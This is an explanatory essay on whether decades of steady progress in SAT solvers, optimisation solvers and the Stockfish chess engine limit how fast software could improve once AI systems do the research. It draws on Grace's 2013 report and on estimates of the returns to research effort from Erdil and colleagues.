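# Does the pace of human-made software progress limit AI-driven software progress?

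## What does it mean for past software progress to limit future progress?

Software progress means getting better performance out of the same computing hardware. Researchers often express it as a ratio of computing times. If a new program needs one hour on a machine where its predecessor needed ten, software progress has been tenfold. Records show that a few kinds of program have improved fairly steadily in this way for decades. Some people infer that the software behind artificial intelligence (AI) will improve steadily too, even after AI systems take over the work of improving it. Others reply that these records show only what human researchers achieved while the amount of human research changed gradually, so they don't establish a limit on what AI researchers could do. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from SAT solvers, optimisation solvers and chess engines.

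### Solvers, chess engines and how testers score them

A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver determines whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with three variables and four conditions: at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true; at least one of them is false; x1 is false or x2 is true; x2 or x3 is true. Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false meets all four. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but each extra variable doubles the number, and formulas from industry can have tens of thousands of variables. A solver therefore sets one variable, works out what that forces on the others, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also store the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, which guides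 the rest of the search. Engineers use SAT solvers for many tasks, including checking hardware and software for errors.

A linear programming solver finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, when the quantity and all the limits on the choices are weighted sums of the variables. A mixed-integer solver also requires some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline puts on a route. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes branch-and-bound, the method behind most mixed-integer solvers. The solver first solves the problem without the whole-number rule. If a variable that must be a whole number comes out at 2.5, the solver splits the problem into one branch where the variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number solution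 found so far. Manufacturers, energy companies and transport firms use these solvers for planning and scheduling.

Testers usually score all of these solvers by running an old and a new version on the same machine and the same collection of problems, then comparing solving times. The result depends a good deal on the collection. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that the new solvers could solve every problem the old ones could, while the old ones could not solve many of the problems. When an old solver never finishes a problem, testers usually count the time limit as its solving time. But as Koch and colleagues point out, a tester can then reach any speed-up factor by adding more such problems and raising the time limit.

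Chess engines, which calculate sequences of moves and evaluate the resulting positions, need a different score. The free engine Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, and it is stronger than any human even on old computers. To compare engines, testers play them against each other and convert the results into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. The scale is arbitrary, as FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, notes in its rating regulations, and only the difference between two ratings has meaning. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 means 76 percent. In its developers' tests, Stockfish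 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56 percent in a match between the two.

### Same pace, no jumps, no acceleration

"AI software will improve steadily, as solvers did" can be a claim about how fast progress is, whether it is smooth or lumpy, or whether it accelerates. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers the three questions separately.

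The same-pace claim is that software efficiency will keep growing at about the same rate per calendar year. Under this claim, a kind of program that has doubled in efficiency every year will keep doubling about every year. The no-jumps claim is that no single step will be large compared with the usual yearly gain. The no-acceleration claim is that the pace will not keep rising as the software gets better.

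Pace, jumps and acceleration can vary independently, so smooth progress can be very fast. Suppose one solver doubles in efficiency every year, which makes it 16 times as efficient after four years. A second solver doesn't improve for three years and then gains a factor of 16 in the fourth, so it has the same average pace but with a jump. A third doubles every month through many small changes, which is twelve times the pace with no jumps or acceleration. For a fourth, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Each step can still be small, but the pace keeps rising, and in theory any number of doublings fits into ten years.

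Whether progress "accelerates" also depends on the measure. Grace observed that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. For example, when a chess engine's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises roughly in a straight line. For questions about self-improvement, Grace thought the interesting measure is probably the one also used for the inputs. Efficiency is such a measure, because if AI systems do the research, software that runs them twice as efficiently lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. By this measure, a constant doubling time counts as a steady pace.

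### The inference from the record to AI

Each of the three claims has its own support. The same-pace claim rests on extrapolation. Grace suggested that if algorithms robustly become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, might take that long too. Later work on AI has continued the comparison with solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares its measurements with those for commercial optimisation solvers, whose trend it calls surprisingly consistent over a long period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews studies of SAT and optimisation solvers as earlier work on algorithmic progress.

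The no-jumps claim draws on how past gains came about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the quality of today's optimisation solvers to decades of incremental improvements to many components, rather than to any single technique. Perhaps progress on such problems is inherently incremental. If so, an AI researcher would find the same small improvements that a human researcher would have found. But the size of the improvements doesn't directly affect how quickly they could arrive.

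The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, made an argument for the no-acceleration claim. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson asked why the two had improved at roughly comparable rates, even though large companies with heavy internal research make hardware and many small artisans who copy each other make algorithms. One possible explanation, Hanson suggested, is that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful but hard to explore on limited hardware, so algorithms improve as fast as hardware lets people try the ideas out. Hanson wrote that this theory implies less prospect of self-improving algorithms making huge gains. Hanson offered it as a hypothesis with testable predictions, including that algorithms which run as a single sequence of steps would improve more slowly from then on, because improvement in the hardware for them had slowed.

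### The counter-argument in premises

The reply to all this concerns research effort, which means whatever goes into finding improvements. Effort is hard to observe directly, so people measure it by stand-ins such as the number of authors publishing or the number of tests run. The argument goes:

1. People produced the record, and their research effort changed gradually.
2. The pace of software progress depends on research effort.
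3. AI systems can raise research effort far more, and far faster, than people ever did.
4. So the record does not cap the pace of software progress once AI systems do the research.

This conclusion removes a reason to expect a ceiling, but it leaves open whether the pace will rise. It also bears on the same-pace claim much more than on the other two. AI researchers might find the usual small improvements in quick succession, in which case progress would be faster but still have no jumps. For the pace to keep rising, there would also need to be a feedback loop in which better AI software supplies more or better research effort, which in turn produces still better AI software. Alan Turing and I. J. Good saw this possibility in the 1950s and 60s, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

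Made-up numbers show how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that every doubling of effort raises the pace by 40 percent, and that human effort doubles once in twenty years. The pace then rises by less than 2 percent a year. Nobody would notice that in noisy data, and it could vanish if improvements were also becoming harder to find. If AI now multiplies effort by a thousand, which is about ten doublings, the pace rises almost thirtyfold, other things being equal. If a doubling of effort instead raises the pace by only 5 percent, the same thousandfold increase raises it by about 60 percent. Both cases are compatible with a roughly flat trend in the human record, so we can't tell from the trend alone which is closer to the truth.

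Testing Premise 1 requires measuring how fast solvers and chess engines improved and how fast research effort grew over the same years. If effort grew many times over while the pace of improvement stayed level, then large increases in effort have already been tried without speeding up progress. That would be discouraging for anyone who expects AI to speed it up.

Two questions test premise 2: whether more research effort made software improve faster, and whether progress was smooth because effort was smooth or would have been smooth anyway. Hanson's hypothesis that hardware sets the pace directly challenges the premise. If it is right, algorithm gains will happen even with less research funding, "if just a bit later" (*Why does hardware grow like algorithms*), and a great deal of extra effort would speed up progress only a little.

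Premise 3 depends on what changes when the researchers are themselves software. The research group Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI systems can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. But Phil Trammell (2026) argues in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining the work could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

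Even if all three premises hold for effort, the conclusion may not follow, because research has other inputs. Limited compute (computing power) or elapsed time might keep the pace steady. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that fast software progress requires ever larger training runs, though it calls the empirical evidence for this shaky. A more direct way to check premise 3 and the conclusion together is to look at how AI-run research has already affected solvers and other algorithms, and whether AI progress has sped up as AI took over its own research.

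### The warning in Grace's report

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published Katja Grace's report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. MIRI wrote in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, that the report was meant to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", roughly the question of how much further improvement each improvement in machine intelligence would make possible. The six domains were SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. A participant in a forum discussion of the report thought the choice of domains rested largely on which data were easiest to obtain.

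On the first page of the report, Grace gave the extrapolation from doubling times and warned against taking it at face value. Progress on human-level AI may be faster than progress on past algorithmic problems, Grace wrote, because superhuman intelligences would probably be more productive researchers than people. There would also be more of them, with better technology, and the economic value of mature AI would probably attract more investment. For these reasons "raw improvement rates are not necessarily strong indicators" of what happens after human-level AI. Grace proposed studying how output responds to input. Effort varies a great deal between the problems people work on today, so comparing them should give a better picture of what happens when the inputs change.

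The report mostly could not do this, because inputs are harder to measure than outputs. Grace noted that even when a chess program belongs to one known person, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of its ideas come from the wider community. Most of the data are therefore about outputs, and Grace assumed that the number of people working on a problem, and the work done outside the visible group, probably "remain roughly stable over short spans of years". If progress jumps within such a span, something other than a change in effort is probably responsible.

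That assumption seems reasonable for the SAT data, which come from three competitions held between 2007 and 2011. It is much less safe for the chess ratings, which cover four decades. Where the assumption holds, it limits what the data can show about AI, because steady output from steady input doesn't show what a sudden rise in input would have done.

Most of Grace's other caveats are reasons the measured rates may be too high. Problems that improve quickly attract attention, and so do benchmarks, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about. Grace advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. The report lists learning more about the inputs behind progress in each area as future work.

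## How fast did solvers and chess engines improve, and how fast did research effort grow?

Published rates of improvement for solvers range from 5 percent a year to a doubling every year. Much of the spread comes from which problems the testers chose and how they handled problems that the old programs could not solve. Far fewer figures exist for research effort, and the main ones come from a single paper.

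### SAT solvers

Grace analysed about 190,000 solving times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions. The organisers reused some industrial and handmade problems, and for 189 of these Grace compared the fastest time by any solver in one competition with the fastest time two years later. The later time averaged 65 percent of the earlier one, a reduction of 19 percent a year. The organisers also drew new random problems from the same distributions for each competition. For those, Grace compared the fastest times a quarter and three quarters of the way up the range, and found reductions of 12 and 29 percent a year. In the summary, though, Grace put the gain at 5 to 15 percent a year, which is lower than most of the rates in the report's tables.

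A 19 percent annual cut in solving time makes a solver about 24 percent more efficient each year, so efficiency doubles in a little over three years. This may understate progress, because Grace excluded problems that ran out of time from the averages, so a problem that went from unsolvable to solvable added nothing. The figure also rests on only two intervals. Solving times fell by 13 percent a year in the first and 36 percent a year in the second, when the organisers also changed computers.

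Problems chosen in hindsight show much higher rates of improvement. Grace reproduced a list by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva in which one problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it's unclear which hardware the times refer to.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software progress with hardware progress. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. The old solvers on the new computer each solved between 71 and 93 problems, and the new solvers on the old computer each solved between 77 and 106. Both groups solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of their three solvers solved.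 New solvers on the new computer solved at least 188 each. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, but warned that the result might not apply to other problems or solvers.

That test counts problems solved, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) derived one by assuming that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and that SAT software improved at the same rate. Under these assumptions, SAT software improved by 41 percent a year from 1997 to 2018.

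The assumed hardware speed-up looks too large. Doubling every two years for two decades would make computers a thousand times faster, but Koch and colleagues ran the same optimisation code on an old Pentium III and a recent desktop machine and measured a speed-up of about 20 times. The SAT test used a slower Pentium III, so the factor there may have been as high as 40. If software improved only as much as hardware, SAT efficiency doubled every four or five years, or grew by 16 to 20 percent a year. This estimate is rough because the hardware speed-up was measured on a different kind of program, but it is close to the rate in Grace's competition data. Most of the disagreement over SAT therefore seems to come from Marques-Silva's choice of problems and the use of Moore's law instead of a measured speed-up.

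Later competitions don't extend the series, because the organisers keep changing the problems, computers and time limits. In 2025, for example, the SAT Competition moved its main track to new computers and cut the time limit for parallel solvers from 5,000 seconds to 1,000. Solvers are still improving. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that a new version of the university's solver, Kissat, won every category of the main track, far ahead of runners-up that descend from earlier versions of Kissat. In the parallel track, SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) reports that MallobSat led the second-placed solver by only 3 percent. In 2026 a solver built on Kissat won the main track by solving 276 problems, and the parallel winner solved 300, according to SAtRes (2026).

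### Optimisation solvers

Grace reported that mixed-integer programming solvers had roughly doubled in speed each year. The evidence was a test that ran 1,852 real problems on successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, another solver company, designed the benchmark and analysed the results, and had an incentive to show large gains. Grace's warning that fast-improving problems attract attention applies here too.

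Doubling every year for sixteen years would give a gain of about 65,000 times, but Koch and colleagues cite another comparison of the same first and last versions, on 1,734 problems, that found an average speed-up of 68 times, or 30 percent a year. The time limit probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version could solve only 15 percent of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, so for the rest the comparison used the limit in place of the real solving time. Comparing each version with the next probably understates the gain less, because neighbouring versions are closer in strength. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, quotes an estimated 780,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2015 with hardware held fixed, or about 76 percent a year.

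Koch and colleagues' own test covers roughly 2001 to 2020. On mixed-integer problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, better algorithms made solving about 50 times faster, or 22 percent a year. But the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the main modern benchmark, which the new ones solved in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up on that benchmark depends heavily on how these failures are counted. It is 37-fold with a one-hour time limit, 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, and more than 8,000-fold with a heavy penalty for each failure. The 50-fold figure is the most careful estimate, though it covers only problems that solvers could already handle in 2001. It may also slightly overstate the improvement, since developers tuned the new solvers on the benchmark problems.

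Linear programming improved much more slowly over the same two decades, by about ninefold, or 12 percent a year. It had improved faster before then, with algorithms bringing about a thousandfold gain between the late 1980s and 2001, according to earlier work that Koch and colleagues cite. In a presentation, Gurobi (2017) reported little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004. None of the leading solvers used graphics processors for linear programs in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that solvers have more recently begun to use them effectively.

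### Chess engines

Grace estimates that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. Much of the evidence comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds regular progress, apart from a jump in 2008 that came partly from new computers.

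Because the association sometimes upgrades its machines, the ratings mix hardware with software. Grace thought hardware was responsible for about half of the gain, but called the estimates very noisy. A rule of thumb on chess forums was that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for 30 points a year. A leading engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best engine of 2006 with the same number of processors, or about 37 points a year from software. Together these make 67 points a year, more than the total gain of 50, so the even split is only approximate. If software supplied 25 points a year, the same rule of thumb implies that its efficiency grew by about a third each year.

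Better data exist for Stockfish, which Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024. They converted Elo gains into efficiency with a formula recommended by a major contributor to the project. A gain of D points multiplies efficiency by e^(D/143), so a gain of about 99 points doubles it. By this measure, Stockfish became on average 55 percent more efficient each year. That average includes a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

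Recent Stockfish releases seem to have gained Elo more slowly. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, and Stockfish 18 gained up to another 46. Versions 16 and 18 were released 31 months apart, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026), so the gain was at most 36 points a year. By the same formula, that is an efficiency gain of about 28 percent a year. Version 19, also released in 2026, gained a similar amount over version 18. In the Computer Chess Index's own ratings, the gain from version 16 to version 18 was only 20 to 44 points, depending on how much time the engines had per game.

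However, the developers also reported that Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. The releases are 38 months apart, so speed grew by at least 76 percent a year. Elo gains may have fallen anyway because very strong engines draw most of their games, which leaves a better engine less room to gain Elo. The falling gains are therefore weak evidence that Stockfish's efficiency is growing more slowly.

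### Authors and tests

Erdil and colleagues also measured research effort for four kinds of software by counting the distinct authors who had published papers on each in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They didn't print the growth rate of authors, but their tables contain enough to calculate it. Their simplest, "naive" estimate of the returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of authors, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by r gives the growth rate of authors. The efficiency of SAT solvers doubled every two years, which is a logarithmic growth rate of ln(2)/2, or 0.347 a year. Dividing that by the naive r of 4.17 gives 0.083, or about 8 percent a year.

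| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Efficiency growth per year (log) | Naive r | Implied author growth per year (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 11% | 1.51 | 7% |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 35% | 4.17 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 76% | 1.66 | 46% |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 92% | 1.45 | 64% |

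Logarithmic rates are lower than ordinary yearly percentages when growth is fast. Converted to yearly percentages, the author figures are about 8%, 9%, 58% and 89%. An error in the two-year doubling time wouldn't change the SAT figure, because Erdil and colleagues used the same doubling time to calculate r, so it cancels out.

For Stockfish, the measure of research effort is the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a platform where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes to the engine. The number of tests grew by 23 percent a year, a rate of about eightfold per decade, while the engine's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year.

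"A slowly growing workforce" is a fair description of research on solvers. The number of authors doubled roughly every eight years for SAT and every nine or ten for linear programming, so there were nearly six times as many SAT authors after 21 years and more than four times as many linear programming authors after 20. The description fits Stockfish poorly and is wrong for AI. The implied number of reinforcement learning authors grew about sixfold in four years, and the number working on deep learning for computer vision grew several hundredfold in ten, from a very small start.

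The first premise of the counter-argument, that research effort changed gradually, holds for the solvers. But the efficiency of human-made AI software doubled in less than a year while research effort was growing rapidly.

The four fields rank in the same order by growth in authors as by growth in efficiency, and would still do so if SAT solvers doubled in efficiency only every four or five years. This is what one would expect if more effort speeds up progress, but the evidence is weak. There are only four fields, and their efficiency measures differ. The reinforcement learning figure measures sample efficiency (how little experience a program needs to learn a task), not savings in computing time. The vision figure measures the computing needed to reach a given accuracy, and the linear programming figure comes from timed runs. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since researchers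 tend to move into fields where progress is fast. Young fields may also start with easy improvements and few authors, which would produce high growth in both authors and efficiency.

### What the counts miss

An author count gives the same weight to someone who works on solvers full time for a year and someone who contributes to one paper. If typical hours or skill changed over twenty years, the count would not show it. The count also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess, where one could count only the people working on the best engines or everyone who researches game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base. Their category for linear programming is broad and probably includes many people who use linear programming but have never tried to make a solver faster.

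Fishtest counts have a different weakness, which is that they mostly measure computer time. If volunteers lend twice as many machines, measured effort can double even though the developers have no more ideas than before.

Programs also improve through work that nobody counts as effort in their field. Stockfish's developers train its neural networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero, but Fishtest's numbers don't include the work that went into Leela. Houdini, the top-rated chess program when Grace wrote, had one developer, Robert Houdart, but he credited two open-source engines with many of its ideas and said that fans had sent suggestions and even donated hardware. Counting only Houdart's hours would make research look far more productive than it was.

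For optimisation solvers, the largest gap in the effort data is probably work done inside companies. The best solvers are commercial products, and Koch and colleagues could not find out exactly which features each company had added. Huang and colleagues list newer solvers from Cardinal Operations (2019), Alibaba (2020), Huawei (2021 and 2024) and Lenovo (2022), and report that some now rank among the top performers on standard benchmarks. Engineers at these firms may publish little, in which case author counts understate the recent growth in effort.

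These gaps could change the growth rates a good deal, but they would have to be enormous to overturn the first premise for solvers. If effort on SAT solvers grew twice as fast as the number of authors, it would have risen about thirtyfold between 1997 and 2018. AI researchers might bring about a thousandfold rise within a few years, which would still be far outside the solver record.

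## Did more research effort make software improve faster?

Premise 2 of the counter-argument is that the pace of software progress depends on research effort. Economists often write this dependence as an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues applied it to software:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising, so the left-hand side is the pace. E is research effort, and the constant θ (theta) sets the scale. The duplication parameter λ (lambda) determines how strongly the pace responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the pace by 41 percent. If λ is 0, effort makes no difference. One reason to expect a value below 1 is that a second team may repeat the first team's work, which, as Trammell points out, adds almost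 nothing. The difficulty parameter β (beta) determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the pace halves each time efficiency doubles, unless effort rises enough to compensate.

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If effort suddenly doubles and stays at the new level, the pace of progress jumps, then falls as improvements get harder to find. By the time the pace is back where it started, efficiency has doubled r times. For a given r, a higher λ makes the initial boost larger but also makes it fade faster, so λ matters most for premise 2.

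### The Stockfish estimate

The best data come from Stockfish, because its developers measure new versions often and the number of tests per day rises and falls. Erdil and colleagues calculated efficiency from the developers' Elo measurements with the formula described earlier, which gave them 255 data points. They measured effort as the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, averaged over the previous 30 days.

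Erdil and colleagues added a random term to Jones's equation to allow for noise and occasional large jumps like the one in 2020. They then found the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely, and repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied. The best fit was λ = 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079, and β = 0.476, with a standard error of 0.066. This gives r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

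By these figures, doubling the number of tests raised the pace by 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency lowered it by 28 percent. The 31 percent is much closer to the 40 percent than to the 5 percent used for a doubling of effort in the first section's made-up examples. If the same λ held for a thousandfold rise in effort, the pace would at first rise about fifteenfold. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because the number of tests grew only about eightfold per decade. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that economists built Jones's model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and that it may be badly wrong when inputs grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

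To test whether effort mattered, Erdil and colleagues compared their fit with one that fixed λ at zero. If the number of tests had no effect, an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). They also fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the data and checked how well each predicted the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as likely under the version with effort, but Erdil and colleagues consider this only a slight advantage. They think a different model or additional controls could plausibly overturn the finding.

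### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent a year, by the growth rate of tests, 23 percent a year, gives a naive r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

This shortcut follows from Jones's equation only when the pace is constant. That requires the boost from growing effort to exactly offset growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and note that it holds exactly only on a "balanced growth path", where the pace does not change.

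If the fitted values are right, Stockfish wasn't on such a path. A 23 percent rise in tests raises the pace by about 8 percent, but a 55 percent rise in efficiency lowers it by about 19 percent, so the pace should have fallen by about 12 percent a year on average. If tests kept growing by 23 percent a year, the pace would eventually settle at an efficiency gain of about 19 percent a year. Stockfish's average gain was well above that, so it was using up the easier improvements faster than growing effort could make up for. The naive method attributes all of this progress to growth in effort, so its estimate of r is too high.

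The fitted r of 0.825 may instead be too low. Erdil and colleagues used the same conversion from Elo to efficiency for the whole period, but more frequent draws may have reduced the points that a given improvement earns. If so, some of the apparent slowdown comes from the rating scale, which makes the fitted β too high and the fitted r too low.

### Tests are machine time as well as ideas

Fishtest counts mostly measure computer time, so the estimate is evidence that Stockfish improved faster when its developers could run more tests. It doesn't clearly show the effect of adding researchers, since doubling the number of developers without adding computers might have sped up progress by much less than 31 percent, or by more.

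The value of r also depends on this choice of measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring effort as a mix of people and computing, with the growth of each weighted by its share of spending. Those shares are hard to define for a project that runs on borrowed computers, but a hypothetical example shows how much they matter. Suppose developers' time made up half of the effort and did not grow. Doubling the number of tests would then raise total effort by only 41 percent. Since the effect on the pace would be the same, λ and r would both double, taking r from 0.825 to 1.65. That is above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in simple models of automated research.

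Proxies for research effort can also hide a real effect. Erdil and colleagues give the example of patent counts, which rise and fall when the law changes. Those swings have little to do with how much research people are doing, so progress barely responds to them, and a researcher who used patent counts to measure effort would estimate a very low λ.

### One growth figure for each type of solver

For SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only the average growth rate of efficiency over about two decades. Jones's equation has three unknown constants, and finding them takes measurements of efficiency on at least four dates. They therefore used a Bayesian method, starting with a prior (a spread of values that seem plausible before looking at the data) and updating it with the single growth figure. Their prior for both λ and β had a median of 1 and put 90 percent of the probability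 between 0.08 and 12.7. Together, these priors imply a 90 percent range for r from 0.03 to 37.5.

The table compares the solvers' results with those for Stockfish and US productivity. Brackets show 90 percent intervals for the solvers and standard errors (SE) for the other two.

| Field | λ | β | r | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39 (SE 0.08) | 0.48 (SE 0.07) | 0.83 (SE 0.15) | 255 points |
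| SAT solvers | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 0.6 (0.1 to 2.9) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | One growth figure |
| Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.3 (0.3 to 5.0) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | One growth figure |
| US productivity | 1.33 (SE 0.82) | 5.42 (SE 2.51) | 0.25 | 66 yearly changes |

The single growth figure narrowed the estimate of r considerably but barely narrowed the estimate of λ. Doubling effort multiplies the pace by 1.17 at the low end of the interval for linear programming and by about 55 at the high end. The prior also allowed only positive values of λ, so the method assumed that effort speeds up solver progress, and its results are not evidence that it does.

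The SAT figure also assumes that hardware speed doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and its interval does not reflect the uncertainty in that assumption. The measured hardware speed-up suggests a doubling time of four or five years. With that doubling time, the naive estimate of r falls from 4.2 to about 2, and the median would presumably fall too.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the same team, puts more weight on Stockfish than on any field with a single growth figure. Estimates for AI research have the same weakness. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three branches of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and were made in a similar way.

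### Why steady growth in effort hides its effect

More data would not necessarily solve this problem, as the figures for the US economy show. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compiled yearly figures from 1948 to 2014 for total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They estimated research effort by dividing national spending on intellectual property by researchers' wages. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent.

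When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to these figures, they could not reject the hypothesis that effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). In 6 of 100 resampled fits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The cause is that effort and productivity rose almost perfectly together, with a correlation of 0.974. With a correlation that high, 66 yearly changes are only about as useful for telling λ and β apart as three independent ones.

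A simplified version of the same history shows why. Suppose effort grows by exactly 5.15 percent a year and productivity by exactly 1.41 percent. One explanation is that λ is 1 and β is 3.65, so effort matters a great deal and ideas quickly get harder to find. Another is that λ is 0.1 and β is 0.365, so both effects are weak. A third is that both are zero, and productivity would have grown by 1.41 percent a year whatever researchers did. All three explanations fit the history perfectly. But if effort now rose a thousandfold, the pace would at first rise a thousandfold under the first explanation, double under the second, and stay the same under the third.

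So when effort grows steadily, researchers can't estimate its effect from the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes the same difficulty in estimating λ for the whole economy. The problem probably applies to solvers too. The number of authors grew by an average of 7 or 8 percent a year, and if that growth was fairly even, researchers couldn't estimate λ even with a perfect yearly record of solver efficiency. Erdil and colleagues got a usable estimate for Stockfish because the number of tests was much less closely correlated with efficiency.

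### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Sceptics can point out that society has already raised research effort many times over without speeding up progress. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity (progress per researcher) was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

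Some readers object to how Bloom and colleagues measure productivity, which is to divide percentage growth by the absolute number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. The number of transistors added each year has grown enormously, so by that measure researchers have not become less productive. *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, reports an answer from Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors. A new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension lets chip makers fit 5 percent more of them on a chip, whether it held a hundred or a million before. The same reasoning applies to solvers, because a trick that halves solving time can do so for a fast program as well as a slow one.

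The same post argues that we should have expected constant growth from exponentially rising effort. The US economy grew by about 2 percent a year around 1930. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be about 50 percent a year. That it isn't is good evidence against a world in which λ is 1 and ideas never get harder to find. But we can infer little about λ alone, because a high λ with a high β would also have produced steady growth.

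The AI researcher François Chollet took a similar view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He argued that science had progressed roughly linearly even though the number of scientists grew exponentially, computers became far faster and each discovery helped with later ones. Physics, for example, did not improve more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He thought this happened because the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy.

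To illustrate this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random importance and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that they could make with the effort they had available. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then modelled an AI system that makes discoveries about AI and uses them to work faster. If the value of successive discoveries falls exponentially, the system's progress slows towards zero unless its resources grow exponentially.

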